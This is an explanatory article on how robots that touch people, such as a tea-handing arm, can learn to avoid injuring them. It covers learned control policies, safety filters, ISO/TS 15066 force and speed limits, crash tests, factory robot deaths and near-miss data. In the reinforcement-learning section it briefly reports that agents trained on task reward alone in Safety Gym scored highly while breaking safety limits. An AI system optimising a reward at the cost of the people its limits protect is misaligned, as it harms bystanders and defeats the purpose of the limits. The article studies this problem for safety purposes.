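# How robots that touch people learn from past harm to avoid causing injury

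## How a robot decides to move when a person is within reach

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines that touch people, hand them things or work within their reach. Most factory robots do none of this, because a fence keeps people out while the arm moves. A collaborative arm, or cobot, works without a fence and usually has a light frame, rounded edges and limits on speed and force. Assistive and care robots help disabled or older people move about and manage daily tasks. Humanoids have a roughly human shape, often with two legs, and companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing them for homes and workplaces. The type of machine is a poor guide to the danger, because an arm that is probably harmless when sorting foam chips becomes dangerous with a blade in its gripper.

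In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, Kojima, Zhu and colleagues contrast older robots, which generally followed rules written by engineers and worked in closed spaces, with recent ones that run on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. The newer robots learn their control from data, and their developers intend them for homes and restaurants, where somebody is always close by. Kojima and colleagues assume that some accidents will happen there, since a robot will sometimes misperceive the room or suffer a sudden hardware fault. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether robots can learn anything useful from past accidents.

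### Avoiding contact and making contact safely

An engineer can try to keep the robot from touching anyone, or can allow touch and limit its effect on the person. According to *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024), engineers traditionally keep robots and people apart, for instance with safety zones, and typically cap the robot's forces when a task requires contact. *Tangles* (2025), a study of how people experience collisions with robots, quotes a definition of safe interaction that combines both approaches. It requires that there be no unwanted contact and that forces stay below the thresholds for discomfort or injury when contact is necessary.

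The right mixture depends on the job. Farajtabar and Charbonneau use "co-existence" for people and robots in separate workspaces, "co-operation" for those who share a workspace but do not work on the same item at the same time, and "collaboration" for those who work on one task together. Handing over an object is collaboration, and it rules out separation. *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020) points out that the two workspaces must intersect for the object to change hands. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) defines the physical exchange as lasting from when the receiver first touches the object until the giver fully lets go. Both the person and the robot hold the object during that time, so a jerk of the robot's arm passes straight into the person's hand.

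Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot that only avoids contact may halt or back away so often that it never delivers anything. They also note that allowing contact is risky, because even an arm that looks soft can apply a harmful load if it moves fast, carries a lot of mass behind the point of contact, or meets the body with a narrow edge.

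### A mug of hot tea

A robot arm on a stand that hands a mug of hot tea to a seated person is similar to a case Pagliarani and colleagues analyze, in which a humanoid with soft arms passes a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The hazards they list are blunt or sharp contact, pinching by the gripper, spills and falls. A spill is worse with hot tea, but a fall is less likely because the person is seated.

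The most obvious hazard is a blow from the arm or the mug. Its severity depends on the speed, the shape of what hits the person, the part of the body it hits, and the person's ability to recoil, which a chair back restricts. The robot can also trap a hand by closing its gripper on a finger or pressing the hand against the armrest. Where the gripper holds the mug affects this risk. *Intent-Handover* (2025) describes a system that chooses its grasp to leave free the part the person will want, such as the handle, and to keep the gripper away from the person's hand.

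A robot can spill tea into a person's lap without exerting much force on anyone, so a force sensor in its wrist may register nothing unusual. In *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2023), volunteers passed each other a paper cup that was either empty or full to the brim with water. The researchers classed the handover of the full cup as hazardous, although the cup was otherwise identical.

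The arm may also hit the chair and damage itself or property without harming the person. This distinction is easy to lose in practice, since a training signal that counts every collision as one "failure" would score a dented chair leg the same as a bruised wrist.

A robot's approach can also startle a person. In *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues had 29 volunteers take a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved to between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet's edge. The arm moved at 0.25 metres per second in some runs and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in others. Two observers marked signs of startle or surprise in the video, such as twitches, freezing and evasive head movements. The first approach, which nobody expected, produced markedly more of these signs than the later ones.

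The researchers used the later approaches to build a table of how often people reacted at each distance and speed. They then used the table to build a controller that slows the arm so that reactions should stay at or below 15 per cent. They tested it on a small group of eleven people and report success at five of the six distances, although one observer's count also put the 5-centimetre distance over the limit. At the closest distance, about 4 centimetres from the fingertips, the two observers saw reactions in 25 and 50 per cent of approaches, even though the arm moved at only 3 centimetres per second. A handover takes place at about that distance. The rate may well be lower when the robot hands someone a mug of tea, because that person expects the arm to come, while the people in the test were busy with a quiz and did not. But the researchers left the first approach out of their table, so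 it is a poor guide to how someone who has never met the robot will react.

A flinch matters because it can injure someone the robot never touches. *Tangles* cites a study of road incidents involving horses in which 44.5 per cent of the injuries occurred without any impact with the horse. The comparison with robots is loose, but a person who jerks back from a robot while holding a full mug could also be hurt without contact.

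### From sensing to movement

The arm repeats one cycle many times a second. Cameras record the person and the mug, encoders measure the joint angles, and the arm may also have touch or force sensors. The software uses these measurements to estimate the *state*, the facts relevant to the next move: where the mug is, how it is tilted, where the person's hand is and how fast it is moving. Parts of the state stay hidden. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives the example of an image that shows an object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain.

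An *action* is a command for the next short interval, such as moving the gripper slightly or changing its grip. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In the robots discussed here, it is usually a trained neural network. The motors carry out the action, the mug and perhaps the person move, and the sensors measure again.

This cycle can be slow to react, because many current policies produce a run of actions at once to avoid pausing while they compute the next one. Gao and colleagues describe one such policy, π0, which predicts 50 actions together. It executes 25 of them before planning again, which takes half a second at 50 actions per second. During that time, new camera images do not change the planned movement unless something interrupts it. A hand reaching for the mug at one metre per second would travel 50 centimetres in that half second, so a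 faster mechanism has to detect it.

### Learning by example and learning by trial

Developers train policies in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot's arm. The system records the sensor readings and the demonstrator's actions, and training adjusts the network until its actions resemble the demonstrator's. But the network learns little about situations that aren't in the recordings. Competent demonstrators rarely scald anyone when handing over tea, so their recordings contain few examples of scalds or of how to prevent one that is about to happen.

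Developers may also remove the failures that do occur. Gao and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT, a training method, discards unsuccessful demonstrations and actions in which the robot barely moves. On a set of simulated tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time, against 94.5 per cent when the developers kept all the data. Filtering makes sense for a method that copies whatever it receives, but it leaves ordinary imitation with no examples of bad outcomes marked as bad, so learning from harm requires another method.

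*Reinforcement learning* supplies some. Here the designer defines a reward, a number that scores what happens, and the robot learns by trial and error which actions bring more of it. Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the mug, the reward might be 1 for a completed handover and 0 for anything else. Spills do not appear in that formula unless they prevent the handover. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated test tasks, robots trained on task reward alone scored highly while breaking the safety limits.

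The designer can subtract points for a spill, but must then decide how many successful handovers outweigh one scald. A common alternative is to count unsafe events separately from the reward, in a total called the *cost*. Training then maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost per attempt within a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still produce individual attempts that go badly, as Gao and colleagues stress.

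Whatever the reward, a robot learning by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. This *exploration* is what makes the method dangerous near a person. For example, an untrained robot may learn that swinging a full mug quickly throws the tea out only by doing it. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn that exploration can damage the robot, its surroundings or people nearby, and they treat safety during learning as a separate problem from safety once the robot is at work. Caution can also limit learning. They find that detailed recordings of failures and near misses in contact are scarce, so learned robots lack the examples they would most need.

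### What can act between the policy and the motors

A policy may output the wrong movement, or the right one too late, so engineers add other mechanisms that can change or stop a movement. Few robots have all of them. Suppose the policy outputs a command to push the mug forward five centimetres just as the person leans in.

A learned risk check, or safety critic, may come first. It uses past failures to estimate how likely the proposed action is to lead to an unsafe event, which is a breach of a limit set by the experimenters, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If the estimate is high, a recovery policy can take over and draw the arm back. A *safety filter* instead checks explicit conditions, such as a minimum distance between the mug and the person's face, and alters or blocks any action that doesn't meet them. In the arrangement Gao and colleagues describe, the policy only proposes actions,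 and the filter must approve them. The filter needs a fresh estimate of the state and a safe alternative to substitute, but no safe alternative exists if the arm is already moving too fast to stop short of the face.

If the arm touches the person anyway, sensors in its joints or on its surface detect the touch, and a contact reflex can make the arm yield or retreat without waiting for the policy's next output. The last safeguard is the *protective stop*, a halt triggered by a safety function that engineers design and check separately from the policy.

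Stopping is not always safe. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and that cutting the power may release whatever the robot is carrying. If an arm stops while holding a mug of hot tea above someone's lap, the person can still be scalded. Gao and colleagues consider setting the mug down as a fallback, but this works only if there is a suitable surface and a clear path to it.

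Past harm can change some of these mechanisms much more readily than others. Developers train the policy and the risk check on data, so new records of bad outcomes can alter both. A safety filter usually relies on a model of the robot's motion and on limits that engineers choose, although researchers sometimes learn parts of it from data. Reflexes commonly use a set threshold, but Pagliarani and colleagues mention learned touch signals that help to tell an intended touch from a collision. The protective stop is normally fixed, because a stop that changed with every round of training would need checking again each time. A safety claim holds for a particular policy, robot body and set of conditions, and an update to any of these can invalidate it.

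Extra safety mechanisms do not always add as much protection as one might hope. If the hand has moved in the half second since its position was estimated, the policy and the filter both use the same wrong position.

### Three meanings of "learning from harm"

People use the phrase for three quite different processes, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The oldest way to make robots safer after an accident is for engineers to learn from it. They pad a pinch point, lower a speed limit or rewrite the instructions, so the next version is safer even though the robot itself has learned nothing. This is slow, but one accident can be enough because people can investigate what went wrong.

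Learning from past harm can also mean that developers train a model on records of bad outcomes. The records may come from other robots, simulation or written accounts of injuries, and developers can train the model before the robot meets the person it will touch. Statistical methods like this generally need many examples, and the model will have the same gaps as the records.

In the third and most natural sense of the phrase, a robot has a mishap of its own and behaves differently afterwards. Kojima and colleagues divide the control of physical risk into the periods before deployment, before an incident and after one, and they found that earlier surveys of robots with foundation models had generally left out recovery after an incident. Gao and colleagues explain that a new observation during a task can change a robot's next action without changing its policy. An arm that pulls back on touching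 a wrist is reacting to such an observation, and it has learned from the contact only if a later handover goes differently, either because the robot stored a record that it can consult or because further training changed the network. A changed network needs validation before release, so this kind of learning may not be immediate either.

A robot's own mishaps are also hard to learn from because the outcome does not show the cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes on a cup but fails to secure it. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable, or the command late. Spilled tea can have the same causes, and each needs a different remedy: fresher camera data, a better grip on the mug, or faster computation. Training on more spills will not necessarily fix a late command.

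## What counts as harm: force, pressure, pain and context

A robot can learn from past harm only if people have defined what counts as harm and how a machine would detect it. Harm here means injury or damage to health. A doctor can usually recognise it, but a robot arm's sensors measure only quantities such as force, speed and position. Engineers therefore choose a physical quantity that rises with injury and set a limit for it. They mostly use force and pressure for blows and squeezes, but these measures are of little use for scalds or fright.

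### Pain, minor injury and serious injury

*Medical/biomechanical requirements*, guidance from IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, distinguishes the threshold for pain from the threshold for injury. Pain begins when pressure starts to feel painful, and injury begins with swelling or a minor bruise. For more serious harm, *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale from car-crash research, which has seven categories ranging from no injury to death.

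Robot engineers usually set contact limits at the onset of pain, even though pain can occur without injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that hardly any data exist on where mild injury begins in living people, because the known injury thresholds come mainly from cadavers, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents. Researchers can measure pain in volunteers, and it normally starts at a lower load than injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should stay below the injury threshold too.

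Serious injury takes much more force than pain. The usual limit for contact with the face is 65 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 6.6 kilograms, whereas Haddadin and colleagues take 660 N as the force that breaks the upper jaw. For the forehead, the limit is 130 N, and they cite fractures at 2,000 to 3,000 N when the contact area is small. If a robot logged every breach of these limits as an injury, most of the entries would be unsafe events in which nobody got hurt.

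### Brief impact, clamping and the size of the contact

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It distinguishes *transient* contact, in which the body part can recoil from the robot, from *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot can clamp the body part against something else. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots compares transient contact to a bump or knock and quasi-static contact to squeezing, which can do significant damage to a trapped hand.

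The specification gives a maximum clamping force and a maximum clamping pressure for each region of the body. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, so both limits double for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face, skull and forehead.

Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a 100 N push that is mild from a flat, palm-sized pad may hurt from the rim of a mug. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) describe an experiment in which volunteers received impacts and pinches from square-faced metal blocks of different sizes. The average maximum force varied a good deal with block size, while the average indentation depth stayed about the same. Behrens and Zimmermann infer that pain depends on how far the tissue deforms. If so, a force reading is of little use for judging pain unless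 one also knows the shape of what made contact.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force sensor registers 280 N only after the robot has hit someone, so the controller needs a limit it can apply before contact. Speed is the obvious choice, and Zanella and colleagues derive a speed limit step by step.

They treat the robot as one mass, m_robot, moving at speed v towards a stationary body part of mass m_human. A spring of stiffness k between the two stands for the soft tissue. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is

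v* = v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_human)

Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the energy at the start leaves ½μv², where μ, the *reduced mass*, follows from

1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

The spring now holds this energy. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so

½μv² = F²/2k, and therefore v = F/√(μk)

When F is set to the force limit, v is the highest permitted speed at contact. If the person is also moving, v is the robot's speed relative to the person.

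*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the values for the body. For the chest, the clamping limit is 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for a brief blow, the stiffness is 25 N per millimetre (25,000 N per metre), and the mass is 40 kg. Suppose the robot's *effective mass*, the part of its mass that a person would feel at the point of contact, is 10 kg. Then μ is 40 × 10 / 50 = 8 kg, and v is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. At that speed, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules and compresses by about 11 millimetres.

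The same calculation for other regions, again with a robot of 10 kg, gives the last column here.

| Body region | Limit, clamped (N) | Limit, brief (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass (kg) | Speed limit, brief contact (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.78 |
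| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.24 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 |

A heavier robot must move more slowly. Doubling its effective mass to 20 kg lowers the chest limit from 0.63 to 0.49 metres per second. The limit never falls below 0.28 metres per second, because μ cannot exceed the body's 40 kg. The robot's mass hardly affects the limit for a free hand, because the hand is so light that almost any robot knocks it aside.

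If the robot comes down on a person's hand lying on the armrest, the hand is clamped and cannot move away. In the formula, m_human then becomes practically infinite and μ rises from 0.57 kg to the robot's full 10 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the permitted speed drops from 1.36 to 0.16 metres per second. By the same formula, an arm moving at the speed allowed for a free hand would press on the trapped hand with nearly 1,200 N.

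The specification is unclear about this case. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 first defines the two kinds of contact by whether the body part can recoil, then later adds how long the contact lasts. Many modern arms retreat as soon as they detect a touch, so the hand on the armrest may be trapped for only a fraction of a second. An engineer who goes by duration can call that a brief contact and use the 0.6 kg mass of a free hand, which allows a speed of 1.36 metres per second. Another who accepts the 280 N limit but treats the hand as immovable gets 0.32 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues treat the hand as immovable, and they are surely right, because a short contact does not make a hand on an armrest free to move.

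The formula is also only a model, and the speed it gives can be too low or too high. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions between three robots and a device that imitates the back of a hand. In some set-ups, a robot could move at up to four times the formula's speed and still meet the force limits. Soft padding alone cut the force of brief impacts by about 40 per cent. However, the specification estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, and Zanella and colleagues point out that the true figure is higher in some postures, which makes the calculated speed too fast.

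### Where the pain limits come from

IFA's researchers first searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by external loads. A team at the University of Mainz then pressed a small plunger slowly against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body to find how hard it could press before pain began. Zanella and colleagues trace the limits to both efforts. Behrens and Zimmermann, however, write that the limits come from a literature survey and that no experiment on people ever verified them. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues also call most of the limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The disagreement may be mainly about impacts, because the Mainz team tested only slow pressing and the limits for brief contact are the slow-pressing limits multiplied by a factor.

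Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, a German institute, tested impacts and pinches directly on more than 100 volunteers, using a pendulum and a pressing device. Behrens and Zimmermann list the resulting limits for brief contact. The limit for the back of the hand is 250 N, close to the existing 280 N, but the limit for the breastbone is 110 N instead of 280 N, and for the abdominal muscle 80 N instead of 220 N. With the new force and stiffness for the breastbone, the chest example above gives about 0.24 metres per second instead of 0.63. ISO kept the old limits unchanged in its 2025 standard for industrial robots, but work on revised thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from DIN, the German standards body.

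Contact can still hurt even below the new limits. Behrens and Zimmermann place the limits at the 75th percentile of the forces measured in the volunteers. If those are the forces at which pain began, about three in four volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. Most of them would presumably not have been injured, because pain begins at lower forces than injury does.

### Crash tests with robots

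Haddadin and colleagues tested how badly a robot could hurt someone. At the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, they drove a 14 kg lightweight arm, with an effective mass of about 4 kg, into a standard crash dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. All the measures of injury to the head, neck and chest fell within the lowest quarter of the safest band used in European car ratings. The researchers then let the arm hit a human volunteer, at up to 1.5 metres per second on the head and 2.7 on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and observed no injury. This supports the dummy results, but a test on one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

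They next tested industrial robots of 54, 235 and 2,350 kg against a simplified dummy head. They mainly measured the Head Injury Criterion, which car engineers calculate from the head's acceleration. It rose with speed but levelled off as the robots got heavier. Under the spring model, this is because being struck by an enormously heavy robot at 2 metres per second is much like walking into a wall at the same speed. They concluded that a blunt blow at up to about that speed is very unlikely to threaten life if the head is free to move, whatever the robot weighs.

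But the measures used for cars separate fatal crashes from survivable ones and do not register smaller injuries. The recorded forces were large enough to fracture facial bones. In simulations with pessimistic assumptions, a heavy robot could break most facial bones at speeds between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. So the crash tests do not contradict the much lower speed of 0.14 metres per second in the table, which is meant to prevent pain.

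The results were far worse with the head clamped. In simulation, the lightweight arm exerted 600 N on a trapped upper jaw at 1 metre per second, just under the fracture force, and broke it at 2 metres per second. The largest robot reached 23,600 N. An arm that is almost fully stretched out can also exert a very large force while hardly moving, much as a person can push hardest with a nearly straight leg. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that even the lightweight arm could break a trapped jaw this way, so a speed limit alone would not prevent the injury.

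In the tests, the force of a hard blow to the head peaked and passed within 6 to 10 milliseconds, and neither the arm's collision detection nor an ideally fast trigger lowered the injury measures. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports the same weakness in systems that stop after detecting contact. Protection from the first blow therefore has to come from low speed, low mass or padding. In the slow clamping case, however, a simulated reaction kept the force below the fracture level.

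Haddadin and colleagues include cuts and stabs in their classification of robot injuries, but the impacts described here were blunt. They expected some tools to require lower limits than the rules of the time set. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact, with an instruction to avoid sharp contact altogether, so it gives no usable limit for a robot that hands someone a kitchen knife.

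### Injury data inside the controller

Haddadin and a larger group later turned such measurements into a rule for limiting a robot's speed. *A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause* (2012) relates the mass, speed and shape of an impacting object to the medical severity of the resulting injury. As the arm moves, a supervising program calculates the effective mass at each point that might hit someone, then uses this relation to cap the speed according to that mass and the point's shape. The robot relies on injury data that people collected in a laboratory rather than on accidents of its own, so the rule can protect only against kinds of contact that somebody has tested.

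How much faster such knowledge lets a robot move depends on what the robot can detect. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a commercial arm, the Franka Emika Panda, without a gripper or load. With data on the arm's exact effective mass, which body part it might hit and whether that part could be clamped, the controller could let the arm approach an unclamped hand at 2.2 metres per second on average, a chest at 1.5 and a face at 0.22. Without this information, the controller has to assume a clamped face every time, which limits the arm to about 0.10 metres per second. Relying on cameras to identify the body part therefore allows faster movement, but a camera that mistakes a face for a hand would let the arm move ten times too fast.

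Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try another way to let the robot move faster. Their controller makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which lowers m_robot in the formula and raises the permitted speed. They report that the arm moved faster in simulation while staying within the limits. This seems unlikely to help in a hard blow to the head, because Haddadin and colleagues found that the motors could not act before the impact peaked.

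### Cases that force limits do not settle

Suppose the arm hands its mug of hot tea to a four-year-old. It moves slowly, touches the child's fingers with a few newtons of force and lets go at the right moment. The robot stays within every limit in the table, but the child then tips the mug and is scalded. The danger came from the heat of the tea and the child's weak grip, which force limits don't cover. The same handover to a steady-handed adult would have produced identical sensor readings and no injury. A usable definition of harm must therefore include what happens to the person, even after the robot has let go, and the robot needs to know what it is carrying and who will receive it. Whether AI models can recognise such context has to be tested separately.

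The 2025 ISO standard reflects that danger depends on the task as well as the machine. Zanella and colleagues explain that engineers can no longer design and validate a robot by itself as collaborative, only an application.

A push that saves someone is harder to judge. Salge (2017), in *Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans*, imagines a robot that shoves a person out of the way of a falling object. The shove may cause a bruise, which is an injury, but the person would have fared worse without it. A robot that strictly obeyed a force limit would let the object fall on them. Salge also mentions that a care robot can't catch an old person who falls if it shuts down whenever someone comes near. Instead of fixed rules, he proposes that robots preserve people's "empowerment", meaning their ability to affect their own situation. Injury reduces it severely and restraint reduces it for a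 while, so a shove can be the better choice. He concedes that the method needs to become much more efficient before it can easily run on any robot.

To judge an action by comparing it with the alternative, the robot has to predict what would have happened otherwise. If it shoves someone to protect them from a falling object that would have missed, it has used force on them for no benefit. An arm that serves tea will rarely have the chance to rescue anyone, so a fixed limit with no exceptions is probably better for it.

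Fear can do harm without any contact. *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) counts adverse psychological effects among the ways an interaction can hurt a person. Being briefly startled does not damage a person's health, but lasting distress may. Speed limits based on pain do not address either. In the tablet experiment described earlier, people still reacted to an arm that moved towards their fingers at 3 centimetres per second, a fifth of the strictest speed limit in the table.

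The limits also don't cover some physical injuries. Haddadin and colleagues left secondary impacts, such as hitting the floor after a blow, to later research. Zanella and colleagues add that long or repeated contact can strain muscles and joints without producing a high peak. For example, a robot that helps someone dress may pull on the same stiff shoulder every morning.

The most serious objection is that the limits may not apply to someone who is 85 and frail. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and Behrens and Zimmermann intend their data to describe people of working age. ISO restricts the specification to industrial robots and says only that its principles can be useful elsewhere. Haddadin and colleagues warn that even their fracture data, which come from cadavers, do not apply to children or elderly people.

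Pain works as a safety limit only because it normally comes before injury. In someone with fragile skin or brittle bones, the thresholds for pain and injury may be much closer together. Someone with reduced sensation could even be injured before feeling pain, in which case a limit based on that person's pain would be too high. An engineer can add a safety margin by lowering the permitted force. Halving the force also halves the permitted speed, because speed is proportional to force in the formula, but these studies don't show whether that is enough to protect a frail person.

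## Where a robot's experience of bad outcomes comes from

Records of real injuries could in principle show where limits based on healthy volunteers fail, for instance with frail people, but few such records exist. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched a national census of fatal work injuries by keyword and found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. A neural network commonly trains on many thousands of examples, and developers may not injure people to collect more. They therefore rely mostly on substitutes for serious harm, and how well robots learn to avoid injury depends heavily on how closely these substitutes resemble real injuries.

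| Source | What it records | What it omits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | The setting, the sequence of events and the injury | Often the forces and the robot's sensor data | Expert time, after someone has been hurt |
| Hospital injury data | How people get hurt in daily life, including scalds and falls | Near misses, and injuries too small for a hospital visit | Sorting and interpreting short written accounts |
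| Near misses | Events that came close to harm | The injury that would have followed | Staff time and willingness to report |
| The robot's own failures | Sensor readings and commands up to the failure | Harm that the sensors cannot register | Breakages, supervision and risk to bystanders |
| Failures staged by an operator | A chosen failure with a known starting point | Failures that nobody thought to stage | Operator time and damaged objects |
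| Simulated failures | Every position and speed, over any number of runs | Whatever the simulator models badly, such as skin or sloshing tea | Building the simulator and running it |
| Corrections from people | When a person objected and, if they pushed, in which direction | Dangers they missed or could not push against | The person's effort, and extra contact with the robot |

An operator can stage a failure, for example by steering the arm to tip a mug of cold water over an empty chair. This gives a clear example of a spill without putting anyone at risk. But the deliberate tip may look quite different from the mistakes the robot's own policy would make.

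### Three deaths in factories

Robert Williams, a Ford employee in Michigan, died in January 1979. Sullivan (1987), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, a Michigan Court of Appeals judgment, writes that a transfer vehicle crushed him from behind after he entered the third level of an automated parts store to investigate a malfunction. Other accounts differ on basic facts. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that he went in to fetch parts by hand and dates the death a day earlier. According to Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, a robot's arm hit him in the head, and his family claimed that the machine lacked even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million against Litton, the manufacturer, which later settled.

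Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory, died in July 1981 while trying to fix a robot. Posch explains that unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally started the robot. His colleagues did not know how to turn it off.

Japan extended its workplace safety rules to industrial robots in 1983. *Labor Law*, by Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, describes the change as a belated response to a growing number of accidents rather than to any one death. Employers had to take precautions such as putting railings or fences around a running robot. They also had to make sure workers programming a robot within its reach could stop it in an accident, and had to have its brake and emergency stop checked before that work began. A fence alone would not have saved Urada, who climbed over one, so the rules on stopping the machine are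 more relevant to his case.

The best-documented death happened at a die-casting plant in Michigan in July 1984. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, an operator with 15 years' experience entered the working area of a hydraulic robot, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. A safety rail with an interlocked gate guarded the area, but the rail left gaps of 48 and 81 centimetres. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post, and the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague found him after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Rescuers gave up on the robot's hand-held controller and used one from another robot to free him. He died five days later.

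X-rays showed no damage to his bones or internal organs. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* attributes his death to brain damage after his heart and breathing stopped. A robot that has stopped moving can therefore still kill if it keeps pressing. The company had installed the post as a safety device to restrict the arm's movement, and CDC adds that nobody at the plant seems to have recognised it as a hazard.

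Afterwards, the employer closed the gaps with a chain-link fence. That December, NIOSH published *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). Similar deaths still occurred. In *Working with robots*, Etherton and Collins (1990) compare the case with one in which a robot pressed down on a machine operator's chest while his back was on a conveyor. Both men had entered a guarded area. In *Analysis of Fatal Accidents Caused by Industrial Machines*, Umezaki and Shimizu (2005) think such accidents recur because investigators do not fully establish the original causes and nobody turns the findings into general engineering knowledge.

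The tea-serving arm could learn very little from workplace accident records. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012), in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, found that robot accidents in Japan most commonly happen when people enter the robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. The lessons concern fences, locked switches and repair procedures, whereas a person waiting for tea is supposed to be within the arm's reach. Hospital data are more relevant because they cover scalds and falls at home, but those injuries rarely involve a robot.

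### What the counts miss

Official statistics often class robot accidents with those caused by other machines, which makes them hard to find, and investigations cover only a few. According to Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019), NIOSH's database of investigated deaths contained only two robot fatalities besides the one in the article, from 1984 and 2001, and neither is the conveyor death that Etherton and Collins describe. For Japan, Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* gives a Labour Ministry official's count of ten deaths in nine years, six after the robot moved unexpectedly. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of hours people spent near robots, which these figures don't include.

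Reports can arrive late or not at all. Japanese officials did not disclose Urada's death until December 1981, five months after it happened. The CDC called the die-casting death the first documented robot fatality in the United States, although Williams had died in the same state five years earlier. The agency may not have known of his case or may not have counted a transfer vehicle as a robot.

The public record of bad outcomes with humanoids so far consists largely of video clips. Mint reported in 2026 that one had kicked a small child during a performance in China and that another had danced out of control in a restaurant. Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. That is mildly reassuring at best, since the companies have an interest in reporting no serious harm and the machines are only starting to enter workplaces. Some now weigh nearly 200 pounds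 (about 90 kilograms), so a fall could do far more damage than a kick from a small one.

A clip of the kick is also poor training data. It can show that a leg struck a child, but not how hard, or whether the robot failed to detect the child or was playing back a fixed dance routine. Public and spectacular failures are also overrepresented in clips, since footage of a care robot bruising someone's wrist in a bedroom is unlikely to spread widely.

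### When a near miss can stand in for an injury

Japanese safety researchers call a near miss *hiyari-hat*. *Safety problems in on site construction work processes* defines it as an experience that by luck causes no injury but might have caused one under slightly different circumstances. A 1993 survey used questionnaires to collect such experiences from construction workers. Questionnaires are cheap and don't require anyone to be hurt first, but they depend on people noticing the danger, remembering it and being willing to admit it.

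It is hard to judge which differences in circumstances count as slight. If the arm swings the full mug through the place where the person's face was a moment earlier, and misses only because they happened to lean back, the event is a fair substitute for an injury, because the same movement would have hit them without that luck. If a protective stop halts the arm 20 centimetres away, as designed, the policy still made a mistake, but an injury would have required the stop to fail as well. Treating the two events as equally close to harm would exaggerate the danger of the second.

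When a robot drops an empty mug, the cause may be the same weak grip that would spill hot tea, so the robot can use the drop to learn how to hold mugs. It can learn little from the drop about how badly a spill would hurt someone, because that depends on how hot the tea is and where it lands.

Training on drops can even increase the risk of injury. A robot that learns only to avoid dropping mugs may grip harder and let go later. It would drop fewer, but it would also tug against the person's hand and might spill tea on them. Designers therefore need to check whether the changes that make drops rarer would also make injuries rarer.

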